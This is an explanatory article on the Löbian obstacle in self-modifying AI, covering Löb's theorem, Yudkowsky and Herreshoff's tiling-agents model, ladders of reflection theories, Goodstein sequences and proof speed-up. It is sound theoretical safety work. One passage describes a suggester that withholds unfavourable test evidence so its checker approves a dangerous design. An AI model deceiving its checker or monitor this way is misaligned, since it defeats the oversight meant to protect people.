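# Does the Löbian obstacle limit how capable a self-improving AI can become, or only what it can prove about its successors?

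## What is the Löbian obstacle, and what would it have to show to limit self-improvement?

The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty in the theory of self-modifying artificial intelligence. It arises when a machine that acts only on what it can prove considers building a successor that will also act on what it can prove. The successor could be another machine or a changed version of the original. Before handing over, the machine needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. But if the successor reasons from the same axioms or stronger ones, a consistent machine cannot prove this. That follows from a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described its consequence for AI in a 2013 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit.

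The Löbian obstacle attracts attention because it might limit recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to improve. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, which would do the same in turn. If a theorem of logic blocked this process, no amount of hardware or data could remove the limit. But the theorem may rule out only one method of checking a successor. In that case it affects how safely machines can improve themselves and leaves open how capable they can become.

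### Proof, consistency and soundness

A formal system, or theory, is a fixed set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements, called theorems. A proof is the written derivation of a theorem. The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), which describes the whole numbers. PA builds the numbers from 0 with an operation S, meaning "the next number after", so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. It has an axiom for adding zero, x + 0 = x, and an axiom for adding a next number, x + Sy = S(x + y). A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 starts with S0 + S0. The axiom for adding a next number turns this into S(S0 + 0), and the axiom for adding zero turns that into SS0. A computer can check both steps by matching symbols.

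A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. PA has an axiom that 0 does not come right after any number. If we add the axiom 1 = 0, the enlarged theory also proves that 0 comes right after a number, namely 0 itself, which is a contradiction. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so this theory proves 2 + 2 = 5 as well as 2 + 2 = 4.

Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true. If we replace PA's axiom that 0 is not the successor of any number with the axiom 1 + 1 = 0, the resulting theory is consistent, because all its axioms hold on a two-hour clock, where one hour after 1 is 0. But the theory is unsound, because 1 + 1 = 0 is false for the numbers we count with. A machine that acts on proofs needs a sound theory, since a theory that is only consistent may prove that an action will reach the machine's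 goal when it will not.

### What Gödel and Löb proved

Formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, so they can be coded as numbers. Arithmetic can then express the relation "the number m codes a proof of the sentence with code n". For a theory T, □φ is the sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in T", while T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ. The sentence Con(T), "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T", expresses the consistency of T.

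Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to every theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list:

If T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).

This casts no doubt on PA. Set theory, which is stronger, proves Con(PA) without trouble. What PA lacks is a proof of its own.

Löb's theorem concerns soundness in the same way. Anyone who trusts T will accept, for each sentence φ, the conditional □φ → φ: if T proves φ, then φ. The whole collection of these conditionals is the soundness schema. Löb proved that T can establish very few of them:

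If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

In T's own language, Löb's theorem is written □(□φ → φ) → □φ. So T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ, in which case the conditional adds nothing. When φ is 0 = 1, the conditional is equivalent to Con(T), so a theory that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result, and *Löb's theorem*, a page on the mathematics wiki nLab, introduces the theorem as a generalization of it.

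*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates the surprise with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes that was then open. A mathematician with no idea whether the hypothesis was true would still have been tempted to claim that if it is provable, it is true.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, gives a simpler example of what would follow if PA could prove such a claim. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the conjecture itself, with no further reasoning about primes, so the conditional is as hard to prove as the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, PA can also verify a counterexample by a finite calculation, and it therefore proves both the conjecture and its negation.

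The conditional can still be true. If PA is sound, every instance of its soundness schema is true, and a person or a stronger theory may accept them all. Löb's theorem restricts what T can prove about itself, which becomes a problem for an AI that acts only on what T proves.

### Capability, axioms and trust

Arguments about the obstacle often conflate a system's capability, the strength of its axioms, and what it can prove about a successor. Capability is how well a system achieves goals across tasks, and it depends on speed, search, knowledge and hardware as well as on axioms. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) formally defines capability as the probability that a system solves a task drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Proof-theoretic strength is how much a theory can prove given unlimited time. Provable trust holds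 between a parent agent and its successor when the parent has a proof that whatever the successor does will meet the parent's goal. The *tiling agents* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the online forum where much of this work first appeared, describes a version for agents with shared axioms, in which trust comes from a formal proof that the later agents' conclusions will be true.

A program's capability, the strength of its axioms and its ability to trust another program can vary separately. Imagine two theorem-proving programs that both use PA, one on a laptop and the other on a machine a thousand times faster with a better search method. Their axioms are equally strong, but the fast one gets far more done in a day. Adding Con(PA) to the laptop's axioms makes its theory stronger, since PA cannot prove that sentence, but the laptop is no faster and has no new information about chemistry or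 chess. As for trust, if both programs use plain PA, the laptop cannot prove that the fast machine's reasoning is sound in general, even though both reason from the same axioms.

There are two claims to test. The strong claim is that the Löbian obstacle stops self-improvement or caps the capability that a self-improving system can reach. The weak claim is that it only prevents a parent from delegating to an equal or stronger reasoner based on a general proof that the reasoner is sound.

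One argument leads from the theorem towards the strong claim. A parent without a general proof could still check its successor's conclusions one at a time, proving for each action that it serves the goal. But it would then have to do beforehand all the reasoning it wanted a successor for, so it would never gain from a successor that thought of something new. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* compress this argument into the claim that a machine cannot, "without essentially reproving everything", rigorously verify inside the same formal system that an improved version will pursue its goals.

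The argument has force for that particular machine. Extending it to a ceiling on self-improving systems in general requires three more premises. The first is that all such systems must approve their changes by proof. The second is that the proof must cover the soundness of an entire theory, although many useful changes, such as a faster sorting routine, require only a proof that the new code gives the same output as the old. The third is that no other logical or probabilistic arrangement would let a parent reasonably approve a change. Löb's theorem doesn't establish any of these premises. They need separate arguments because they are claims about how machines improve and what counts as a good reason to trust one.

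### Who holds which claim

No serious author appears to defend the strong claim that the obstacle limits how capable a self-improving AI can become, and the people who named the obstacle did not. Yudkowsky presented the 2013 paper in a forum post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, whose abstract describes the obstacle as a product of the most straightforward formalism and reports technical methods for avoiding it. The post also explains that proofs are desirable because independent risks of catastrophe accumulate with each self-modification. If the risk is one in a thousand per change, a system has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand changes. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk at each step.

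Yudkowsky conceded in the same post that the paper was very far from describing how a realistic AI would work. He argued that people who cannot solve the simple version must be a long way from building a *stable* self-modifying AI, one whose goals survive its own revisions. A commenter was blunter, writing, "Nobody said you needed to solve the Lob problem to build an AGI." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system competent at roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks.) Yudkowsky's position combines the weak claim with a judgement that the missing proof matters for safety.

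Later writers include Löb's theorem in lists of difficulties for self-improving AI, where it is easier to mistake for a barrier. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, lists it with the procrastination paradox, in which a system never changes its code because making the change later always looks as good as making it now. Yampolskiy writes that the paradox will prevent the system from modifying itself, but this is true at most of a system that reasons in the way the paradox requires. Any limit from Löb's theorem is likewise restricted to systems that reason in the way the theorem requires.

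Papers from 2026 make more careful claims. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, name two formal obstacles to recursive self-improvement: the Löbian obstacle and Rice's theorem. Under Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. They judge that such constraints bound self-improvement "without precluding its existence". Their own theoretical design avoids both obstacles by simulating a program for a limited number of steps and requiring approximate trust only over those steps. The drawback they name is that the system only approaches the best possible result as the number of steps grows without limit. They take this limitation from earlier work on growth rates and computability, so even the "bound" in their account does not come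 from Löb's theorem.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position, starting from engineering practice. They study automatic checks that accept or reject a proposed update, and prove that, across all possible programs, no check that always finishes can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. They cite the Löbian obstacle as a related result, and add that their theorems do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur.

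Majumdar (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion in *The Relativity of AGI*, which defines general intelligence as a property that an agent has only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them and a resource budget. Because this is a property of behaviour, Majumdar applies Rice's theorem and concludes that no procedure, including one the agent runs on itself, can correctly determine for every agent whether it has general intelligence. Schemes for recursive self-improvement that rely on such self-certification are therefore "ill-posed", though Majumdar allows that an agent may still improve its measured performance on tasks it has observed. The argument uses results from Rice, Gödel and Tarski, but not Löb's theorem. Rice's theorem rules out a test that is right about every agent but still allows a proof about one particular successor, whereas the Löbian obstacle arises even with a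 single successor, provided it shares its parent's axioms.

*Diminishing Returns* comes closest to the strong claim. In it, Majumdar writes that fundamental logical limitations, including Löb's theorem, constrain long-run growth in capability. The paper's main theorem is that each expansion of a system must eventually add less and less. Majumdar assumes that the probability of solving a random task never falls, and since it cannot exceed 1, the gains must shrink towards zero. They would shrink in the same way even if the system were on course to solve every task. Majumdar states that the proof does not use the logical results.

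Those results are meant to show instead that every system in the expanding series leaves some logical task unsolved. Each system's theory does have a sentence that it neither proves nor refutes. Majumdar infers that the system cannot settle that sentence, because the sentences a theory settles are a subset of the tasks its system solves. But the system may also solve tasks outside that subset, including this one. The inference holds only if the system can answer solely by a proof in its current theory, which is the same assumption the strong claim depends on. Even under that assumption, the unsolved sentence may carry a negligible share of the probability the paper uses to measure capability, and the next system in the series, which has a larger theory, may prove it.

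## Why can a reasoner not prove that an equally strong successor reasons soundly?

The proof of Löb's theorem takes thirteen short lines and assumes so little that the theorem applies to almost any system able to reason about its own proofs. Löb was answering a question about self-reference. Gödel had shown that PA cannot prove a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, which makes that sentence true. The logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about a sentence that asserts its own provability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. Such a sentence could apparently be provable and true, or unprovable and false. Löb found that it is always provable, and his argument applies to far more than Henkin's sentence.

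### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof uses three rules about □, which Löb formulated in the same paper. They hold for PA and for any theory T that extends PA with axioms a program can list.

- Necessitation: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. A proof is a finite object, so when one exists, T can verify it step by step.
- Distribution: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Joining a proof of "if φ, then ψ" to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ, and T can prove that this always works.
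- Internal necessitation: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T proves that whatever is provable is provably provable.

In these rules, T ⊢ φ is a statement we make about T from outside the theory, whereas □φ can appear as a line in T's own proofs (Levine, *Math for AI Safety*, 2026).

The argument also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies one. For any property that arithmetic can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. The sentence contains instructions for computing its own code number, rather than the number itself. Löb's proof applies the lemma to the property "if the sentence with this code is provable, then φ", which gives a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ".

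Now assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. The proof derives φ.

| Line | Theorem of T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → φ) | One direction of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Necessitation, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Distribution, from line 3 |
| 5 | □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ) | Distribution |
| 6 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → □□L | Internal necessitation |
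| 8 | □L → □φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 10 | □L → φ | Lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | L | Lines 1 and 10 |
| 12 | □L | Necessitation, from line 11 |
| 13 | φ | Lines 10 and 12 |

The proof uses the assumption only at line 9. The first eight lines hold for every φ, including false ones, so T proves that if L is provable, so is φ, even when φ is "3 × 5 = 12". This is harmless as long as T cannot infer φ from "φ is provable". If T can make that inference for this φ, it proves L, and then it proves that 3 × 5 = 12.

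Löb's theorem settles Henkin's question. If T proves that a sentence B is equivalent to □B, then T proves □B → B, so by the theorem T proves B.

The proof uses facts about numbers only in the diagonal lemma, so it also works if provability is replaced by anything else that obeys the three rules and allows self-reference. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, a 2024 paper, applies this to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, in which □φ means "the agent knows φ" or "the agent believes φ". Logics of knowledge usually have the axiom □φ → φ, since nobody can know a falsehood. Logics of belief often have the weaker axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. Either axiom makes the logic inconsistent once the agent can form sentences like L. The paper concludes that most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for agents that reason about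 themselves.

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Levine describes a program called FairBot that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that the opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and call the statement that both cooperate φ. Their code ensures that a proof of φ would lead each of them to cooperate, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem PA then proves φ, and both programs cooperate. PA can prove the conditional here because finding the proof causes the cooperation. But for most of what a successor has to prove, such as that a bridge will stand, finding a proof does not make the claim true.

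### From "A0 proved it" to "it is true"

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model has a parent, A1, and a successor, A0, that A1 is considering whether to build. Both have the same goal, G. Suppose G concerns two registers that can each hold a number. Writing two numbers with sum 8 and product 12 earns $20, leaving the registers alone earns $0, and writing a wrong pair costs $1000. The answer is 2 and 6, but the puzzle stands in for one that A1 has not solved and would like A0 to solve.

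A0 acts only on proofs. It writes a pair of numbers only after it has found a proof, in its theory T, that the pair has the right sum and product. If it finds no proof, it leaves the registers alone. For the general case, let Ach(b) mean "action b achieves G". A0's rule is then that for every action b:

A0 does b → □Ach(b)

A1 can prove that A0 follows this rule by reading A0's code and verifying that the part that writes to the registers runs only after a proof checker has accepted a proof. A1 doesn't need to know which proofs A0 will find to do this.

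But the rule is only about what A0 proves, and A1 needs a conclusion about what A0's actions will achieve. Before it can build A0, it must prove that for every action b:

A0 does b → Ach(b)

To get from the rule to this conclusion, A1 needs a bridge, again for every action b:

□Ach(b) → Ach(b)

A1 must infer that an action achieves the goal from a proof in A0's theory that it does. This inference requires the soundness schema for A0's theory, restricted to sentences about which actions achieve the goal. The rest of A1's argument is ordinary reasoning about a program.

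Even with this restriction, A1 cannot prove the bridge if it also uses T and T is consistent. The bridge covers every action, including writing 3 and 5. If T proved the bridge, it would therefore prove "if T proves that 3 and 5 have sum 8 and product 12, then they do". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 3 and 5 have sum 8 and product 12. But T also proves by direct calculation that 3 × 5 = 15, so T would be inconsistent.

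This limit applies even when the puzzle is easy. A1 can work out instantly that 3 and 5 are wrong, but it cannot prove in general that T will never yield a proof that they are right. If T contained a contradiction, A0 could derive anything from it, including 3 × 5 = 12. To rule this out, A1 would have to prove that T is consistent, which Gödel's theorem shows it cannot do.

Giving A0 a stronger theory doesn't help. If A0 uses T with some axioms added, every proof in T is also a proof in A0's theory, and A1 can prove this. So if A1 could prove that the stronger theory is right about which actions achieve G, it could also prove that T is right about them, and T would again be inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

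With these payoffs, a parent that weighed odds would build A0 if it put the chance of a wrong pair below about 2 percent, because a 2 percent risk of losing $1000 roughly cancels a 98 percent chance of gaining $20. A1 cannot use such odds and has no proof, so it leaves the registers alone and gets $0.

For this goal, A1 can avoid the problem by building an A0 that adds and multiplies the two numbers itself before writing them, because PA proves that the usual routines for addition and multiplication are correct. But this only works when a finite calculation can test whether an action achieves the goal. No calculation can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever delete its backups. A successor that has to check this for new programs must often rely on proofs, and its parent then needs the bridge.

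### Why prediction and looser rules do not help

A1 could instead simulate A0, see that it chooses 2 and 6, and check that pair. A1 would then not need to prove that A0 reasons soundly, but it would already have the answer and gain nothing by building A0.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff exclude this kind of approval with the Vingean principle, named after Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, a parent has to judge a smarter successor by general properties, without working out its particular actions. For example, the programmers of a strong chess program can have good reasons to expect it to win even though they can't predict its every move. If they could, they would be able to play as well as it does. In the formal model, the principle means that A1's proof may mention A0's actions only in general phrases such as "for every action b". A1 needs the bridge because it has to reason in this way.

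Limiting the length of A0's proofs replaces the impossibility with a question of how much work A1's proof takes. Suppose A0 only considers proofs of up to a million symbols. If T is consistent, A1 can in principle prove that none of them shows 3 × 5 = 12, if only by checking every string up to that length. This is hopeless in practice, and a shorter general argument is subject to the bounded version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved. Nobody has worked out exactly how much work is needed. In a related open problem, Levine asks how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given a proof of □φ → φ that is k symbols long.

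Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also consider loosening the rule for action, so that A1 has less to prove. One proposal replaces Ach(b) with a weaker, self-referential condition, ψ(b), which means "either b achieves G, or T proves ψ(b)". Both agents act on any b for which they can prove ψ(b). The bridge for the new condition, □ψ(b) → ψ(b), is true by definition, so A1 can approve A0. But Löb's theorem applies to this bridge too, so T proves ψ(b) for every action b. The condition is close to Henkin's sentence, which is provable because it asserts its own provability. An agent that followed this rule could write 3 and 5 in the registers and lose $1000.

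Another proposal lets an agent act if T proves Ach(b), or proves that it proves Ach(b), and so on to any finite depth. This is meant to let A1 treat A0's proof as one more layer. But when A0 acts, A1 can conclude only that T proves "there is some depth at which Ach(b) is provable". To infer that such a depth exists, A1 has to assume that T's proof is correct, so the extra layers don't remove the need to assume that T is sound.

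### Three requirements that conflict

The obstacle arises because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff impose three requirements on an agent at once. One is the Vingean principle, without which A1 could approve A0's actions one by one.

The obstacle also depends on requiring the agent's design to tile. A design tiles if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, generation after generation. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use the word more broadly, for any property that agents maintain over time, and they trace the subject back to agents like A1 that must prove their actions meet a criterion. The tiling requirement rules out a successor with weaker axioms. If A1 could accept such a successor, Löb's theorem would not stop it from proving those axioms sound, and it might well be able to do so.

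The remaining requirement, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the naturalistic principle, is that an agent must treat itself like any other part of its environment. A1 must reason about its own transistors just as it reasons about those in another machine. Ordinary software doesn't do this. A theorem prover can store a result on Monday and use it on Tuesday without first proving that its Monday reasoning was sound, because its programmers wrote it to use stored results. If A1's designers gave it the same built-in permission to act on its own later conclusions, it could keep working without proving anything about itself.

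Under the naturalistic principle, A1 has no such permission. Tomorrow's A1 is another machine that acts on proofs in T, so to approve it, today's A1 must infer that what T proves is true, just as it must to approve A0. The obstacle therefore applies even to an exact copy of A1 and to A1's decision to go on running unchanged.

### The ladder of theories

One response is for A1 to adopt the missing conditionals as axioms. Let T+1 be the theory T with the soundness schema for T added. An A1 that uses T+1 has the conditionals it needs for any A0 that uses T, so it can build that A0. The new axioms are true if T is sound, so adding them is reasonable for anyone who trusts T.

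But now A1 and A0 use different theories. A1 can approve a successor that uses T, but it cannot approve one that uses T+1, because T+1 is also subject to Löb's theorem. Its designers cannot solve this by writing a theory that includes the soundness schema for itself, because by Löb's theorem such a theory proves every sentence.

The designers can repeat the construction. T+2 is T+1 with the soundness schema for T+1, T+3 is T+2 with the schema for T+2, and so on. Each theory proves the soundness schema for every earlier theory in the sequence. An agent that uses T+100 can approve a successor that uses T+99, which can approve one that uses T+98. After a hundred handovers, the current agent uses T and cannot approve a successor that also uses T. Each successor also has fewer axioms than the agent before it, which may or may not matter in practice.

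A theory stronger than all of these does not solve the problem. Let T+ω contain the axioms of T+n for every finite n. An agent with this theory can approve a successor with T+n for any finite n, such as T+1,000,000, but not one with T+ω. It therefore has to pick a particular finite number for its successor, and each later successor must have a smaller number than the one before.

Logicians extend the sequence of theories past T+ω using ordinals, which continue counting beyond the finite numbers. After ω come ω+1, ω+2 and so on, and after all of those comes ω·2. Suppose the first agent uses T+ω·2. Its successor must use a lower theory, such as T+(ω+5). Five more handovers lead to T+ω, whose successor might use T+1,000,000, and a million more lead to T. The chain ends after 1,000,007 handovers. A different choice at either point could make the chain longer, but never endless, because every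 decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. Starting higher only gives the designers more freedom to choose the chain's length.

This argument covers only theories on the ladder, so it leaves open whether an endless chain exists elsewhere. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) describes which chains are possible. A chain cannot be circular. If one theory proves the consistency of a second, which proves the consistency of a third, and so on back to the first, then the first theory can combine these proofs into a proof of its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Two machines with different axioms therefore cannot get around the obstacle by certifying each other.

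An infinite sequence of theories is possible if each one only has to prove that the next is consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay found one that consists of sound theories and can be generated by a program. But A1 needs its successor's theory to be sound, and consistency does not guarantee soundness.

The answer changes for a stronger property called 2-consistency. A theory is 2-consistent if every statement it proves of the form "there is a number x such that, for every number y, a certain calculation on x and y gives a certain result" is true. Walsh and Fedor Pakhomov had already proved that no program can generate an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. Łełyk and Walsh extend this to some sequences that no program can generate. Every sound theory is 2-consistent, and a theory that proves the soundness schema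 for another, with variables allowed in the formulas, also proves that the other is 2-consistent. So no program can generate an endless chain of agents with sound theories in which each parent proves the full schema for its successor's theory, whether or not those theories are on the ladder.

The theorem does not rule out every endless chain of trust. A program can generate an endless sequence of theories in which each is 1-consistent and proves that the next is too. A 1-consistent theory is right about every claim it proves of the form "for every x there is a y that passes a certain test", such as "every request eventually gets an answer". An endless chain may therefore be possible for agents whose goals need only claims of this kind. But the known chains generally rely on self-reference or other special tricks, and no one has found one made of the theories that mathematicians ordinarily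 use.

The other gap comes from the logician Albert Visser, who constructed an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the whole soundness schema for the next. The theories are all consistent, but each proves some false statement that a number passing a certain test exists. An agent that used one of them could approve successors for ever, but it would believe something false. One proposed repair of the ladder uses the same device.

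Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, prove a stronger result about theories that describe sets of numbers as well as numbers. They place one theory below another if the higher theory proves that the lower one is right whenever it proves a statement of the form "for every set of numbers, such-and-such holds". Among theories that really are right about such statements, no sequence descends forever, whether or not a program can generate it. Each of these theories therefore has a rank, an ordinal that measures how far one can descend from it. Above a modest threshold, this rank equals the theory's proof-theoretic ordinal, the usual measure of how much the theory can prove. For agents that use these theories, the same ordinal measures both the strength of their axioms and how far they can pass on this kind of trust.

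## Does a successor with weaker axioms have to be less capable?

An agent that uses the ladder of theories gives up some axioms at every handover, but its hardware, sensors, knowledge of the world and skill at searching for proofs can all improve while its axioms get weaker. Weaker axioms limit which claims an agent can prove and make some proofs longer, and logicians have worked out some of these effects exactly. If fewer axioms always made an agent less able, each approved successor would be worse than its parent, and the Löbian obstacle would limit capability.

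### A theorem that PA cannot prove

Goodstein sequences, which Reuben Goodstein introduced in 1944, show what an agent loses when it moves down from PA+1 (PA with the soundness schema for PA added) to plain PA. To build one, start with a whole number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and carry on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it climbs:

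| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

This sequence reaches zero, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits. The last column shows why it must end. Raising the base leaves the ordinal unchanged, and subtracting 1 lowers it. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so every Goodstein sequence ends at zero.

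The ordinals in this argument all lie below ε₀, the smallest ordinal greater than ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. ε₀ is also the proof-theoretic ordinal of PA, which means roughly that PA can justify induction up to any particular ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself.

Gerhard Gentzen found the reason in the 1930s, and *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) explains his argument. Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA and gave a procedure for turning any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, the procedure would produce an endless decreasing sequence of ordinals. Proving that no such sequence exists would therefore prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that PA cannot show that every Goodstein sequence of the kind above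 reaches zero.

PA+1 can prove Goodstein's theorem. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) points out that PA can verify Gentzen's positive result, that PA proves induction up to α for every ordinal α below ε₀. But PA cannot infer from this that induction up to every such α is valid. PA+1 has axioms that allow this inference, provided the formulas in its soundness schema may contain variables, so that one axiom covers every α at once. This gives PA+1 induction up to ε₀, which implies Goodstein's theorem. *Slow Reflection* (Freund, 2016) describes the same gain in terms of computable functions. PA with a limited part of the soundness schema proves that a certain function has a value for every input, although that function eventually outgrows every function for which PA can prove this.

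*Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) gives an equivalence for Goodstein sequences whose bases follow a rule that a simple kind of program can compute. PA proves that the statement "all of these sequences end" is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA, a limited form of soundness. An agent that moves down to PA can no longer prove Goodstein's theorem because it can no longer prove that PA is sound in this sense.

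How much this matters depends on the task. For each particular starting number, PA still proves that the sequence reaches zero. Suppose a program asks a user for a number and turns off a pump when the Goodstein sequence from that number reaches zero. An agent with PA+1 can prove that the pump will eventually turn off, whatever number the user types, and an agent with PA cannot. But if the user types 4, the pump would have to run for longer than the sun will last, so neither agent should install the program.

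Other losses involve programs that run quickly. Consider a program that takes a number x and checks the first x strings of symbols for a PA proof of 0 = 1. It runs forever if it finds one and stops otherwise. If PA is consistent, the program always stops, and for small x it stops almost immediately. PA cannot prove that it always stops, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. Agents that reason about other agents' proofs would encounter examples like this more often than agents that build bridges.

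### Longer proofs

Proofs of the same theorem can also be far longer in a weaker theory than in a stronger one. Gödel announced this result, known as the speed-up theorem, in 1936. If one theory is suitably stronger than another, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, there is a sentence provable in both whose shortest proof has n symbols in the stronger theory and more than f(n) symbols in the weaker one.

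For example, consider the sentence "PA has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols". (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) If PA had such a short proof, PA could also prove that the proof exists, which would refute the sentence. So if PA is consistent, no such proof exists and the sentence is true. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so this argument gives a short proof in PA+1. PA can also prove the sentence, by checking that no string with fewer than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it. But that proof has at least a googolplex symbols, too many for any agent to write down.

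Gödel originally claimed that, in theories that can talk about sets of numbers, sets of those sets and so on, each additional level makes some proofs much shorter. Decades later, Buss (1994) gave the first publicly known proof of this claim in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, measuring length by the number of inference steps. Buss also gave a second proof that avoids self-referential sentences.

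The theorem guarantees that such sentences exist, but does not show that an agent will need one. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, wrote that logicians could establish large lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems. They could not show that the four colour theorem, whose known proofs are long, lacks a short proof in set theory. Harvey Friedman had found less contrived examples, including one about sequences of finite trees. The number of symbols in its shortest PA proof is at least a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below. But the known short proof uses second-order arithmetic, which is far stronger than PA+1 or even PA+1000, so the example is little evidence of how much longer proofs become when the axioms are only one step weaker.

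Proof length also depends on the choice of axioms for a theory. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (Pakhomov and Daoud, 2026) compares two sets of axioms that yield the same theorems about arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. One set has axioms for induction. The other instead has an axiom for each prime p, which states that every number leaves a remainder from 0 to p − 1 when divided by p.

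Pakhomov and Daoud consider the statement that every number can be divided, with a remainder, by every number up to 2^(2ⁿ). They write this as a formula whose length grows only moderately with n, and induction proves it in a moderate number of steps. Any proof from the other set of axioms must use at least one axiom longer than 2^(2ⁿ − 1) symbols, which is more than two billion symbols for n = 5. So a successor can become much slower at proving theorems without losing any of them, and a designer can sometimes shorten a successor's proofs without making its theory stronger.

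### Who finds the proofs and who checks them

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) separate two parts of a proof-based agent. A suggester proposes actions, together with proofs that they achieve the goal. A checker examines each proof and allows the action only if every step follows from the agent's axioms. The agent needs to trust the checker but not the suggester.

In the earlier example with two registers, a faulty suggester might never propose 2 and 6, or it might propose 3 and 5 with a bad proof, which the checker would reject. In both cases the agent leaves the registers alone. As long as the checker works and its theory is sound, a faulty suggester can make the agent miss the $20 for a correct pair but not lose $1000 on a wrong one. This also assumes that the suggester can affect the world only through the checker and cannot, for example, overwrite the checker's memory.

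An agent can therefore improve its suggester by any method, including methods it can prove nothing about. It can train a neural network on old proofs, copy a heuristic from a rival, or try random changes and keep those that find more proofs. The suggester can also reason from assumptions that the checker does not accept. It might use PA+1000 to work out which action is likely to succeed, and then look for a proof of that in PA. Moving to a weaker theory changes which proofs the checker accepts, but it does not slow the suggester down or limit what it can suggest.

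Yudkowsky and Herreshoff warn that this separation depends on logic being monotonic, which means that adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid. Once the checker has a correct proof, nothing the suggester left out can make the proof incorrect. But omitted evidence can change which conclusion is justified. Suppose a checker approves a bridge design whenever the test results it receives make a collapse unlikely. A suggester could pass on nine genuine results from tests that the design survived and withhold one from a test that it failed, and the checker would approve a dangerous bridge. An agent that weighs evidence therefore has to consider how its suggester chooses what to present.

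### A thousand handovers

An agent that starts with PA+1000 can have a chain of a thousand approved successors, the last of which uses PA. Along the chain, the proof-theoretic ordinal falls from ε₁₀₀₀ to ε₀. The ordinals ε₁, ε₂ and so on are the ones after ε₀ that also satisfy ω^α = α.

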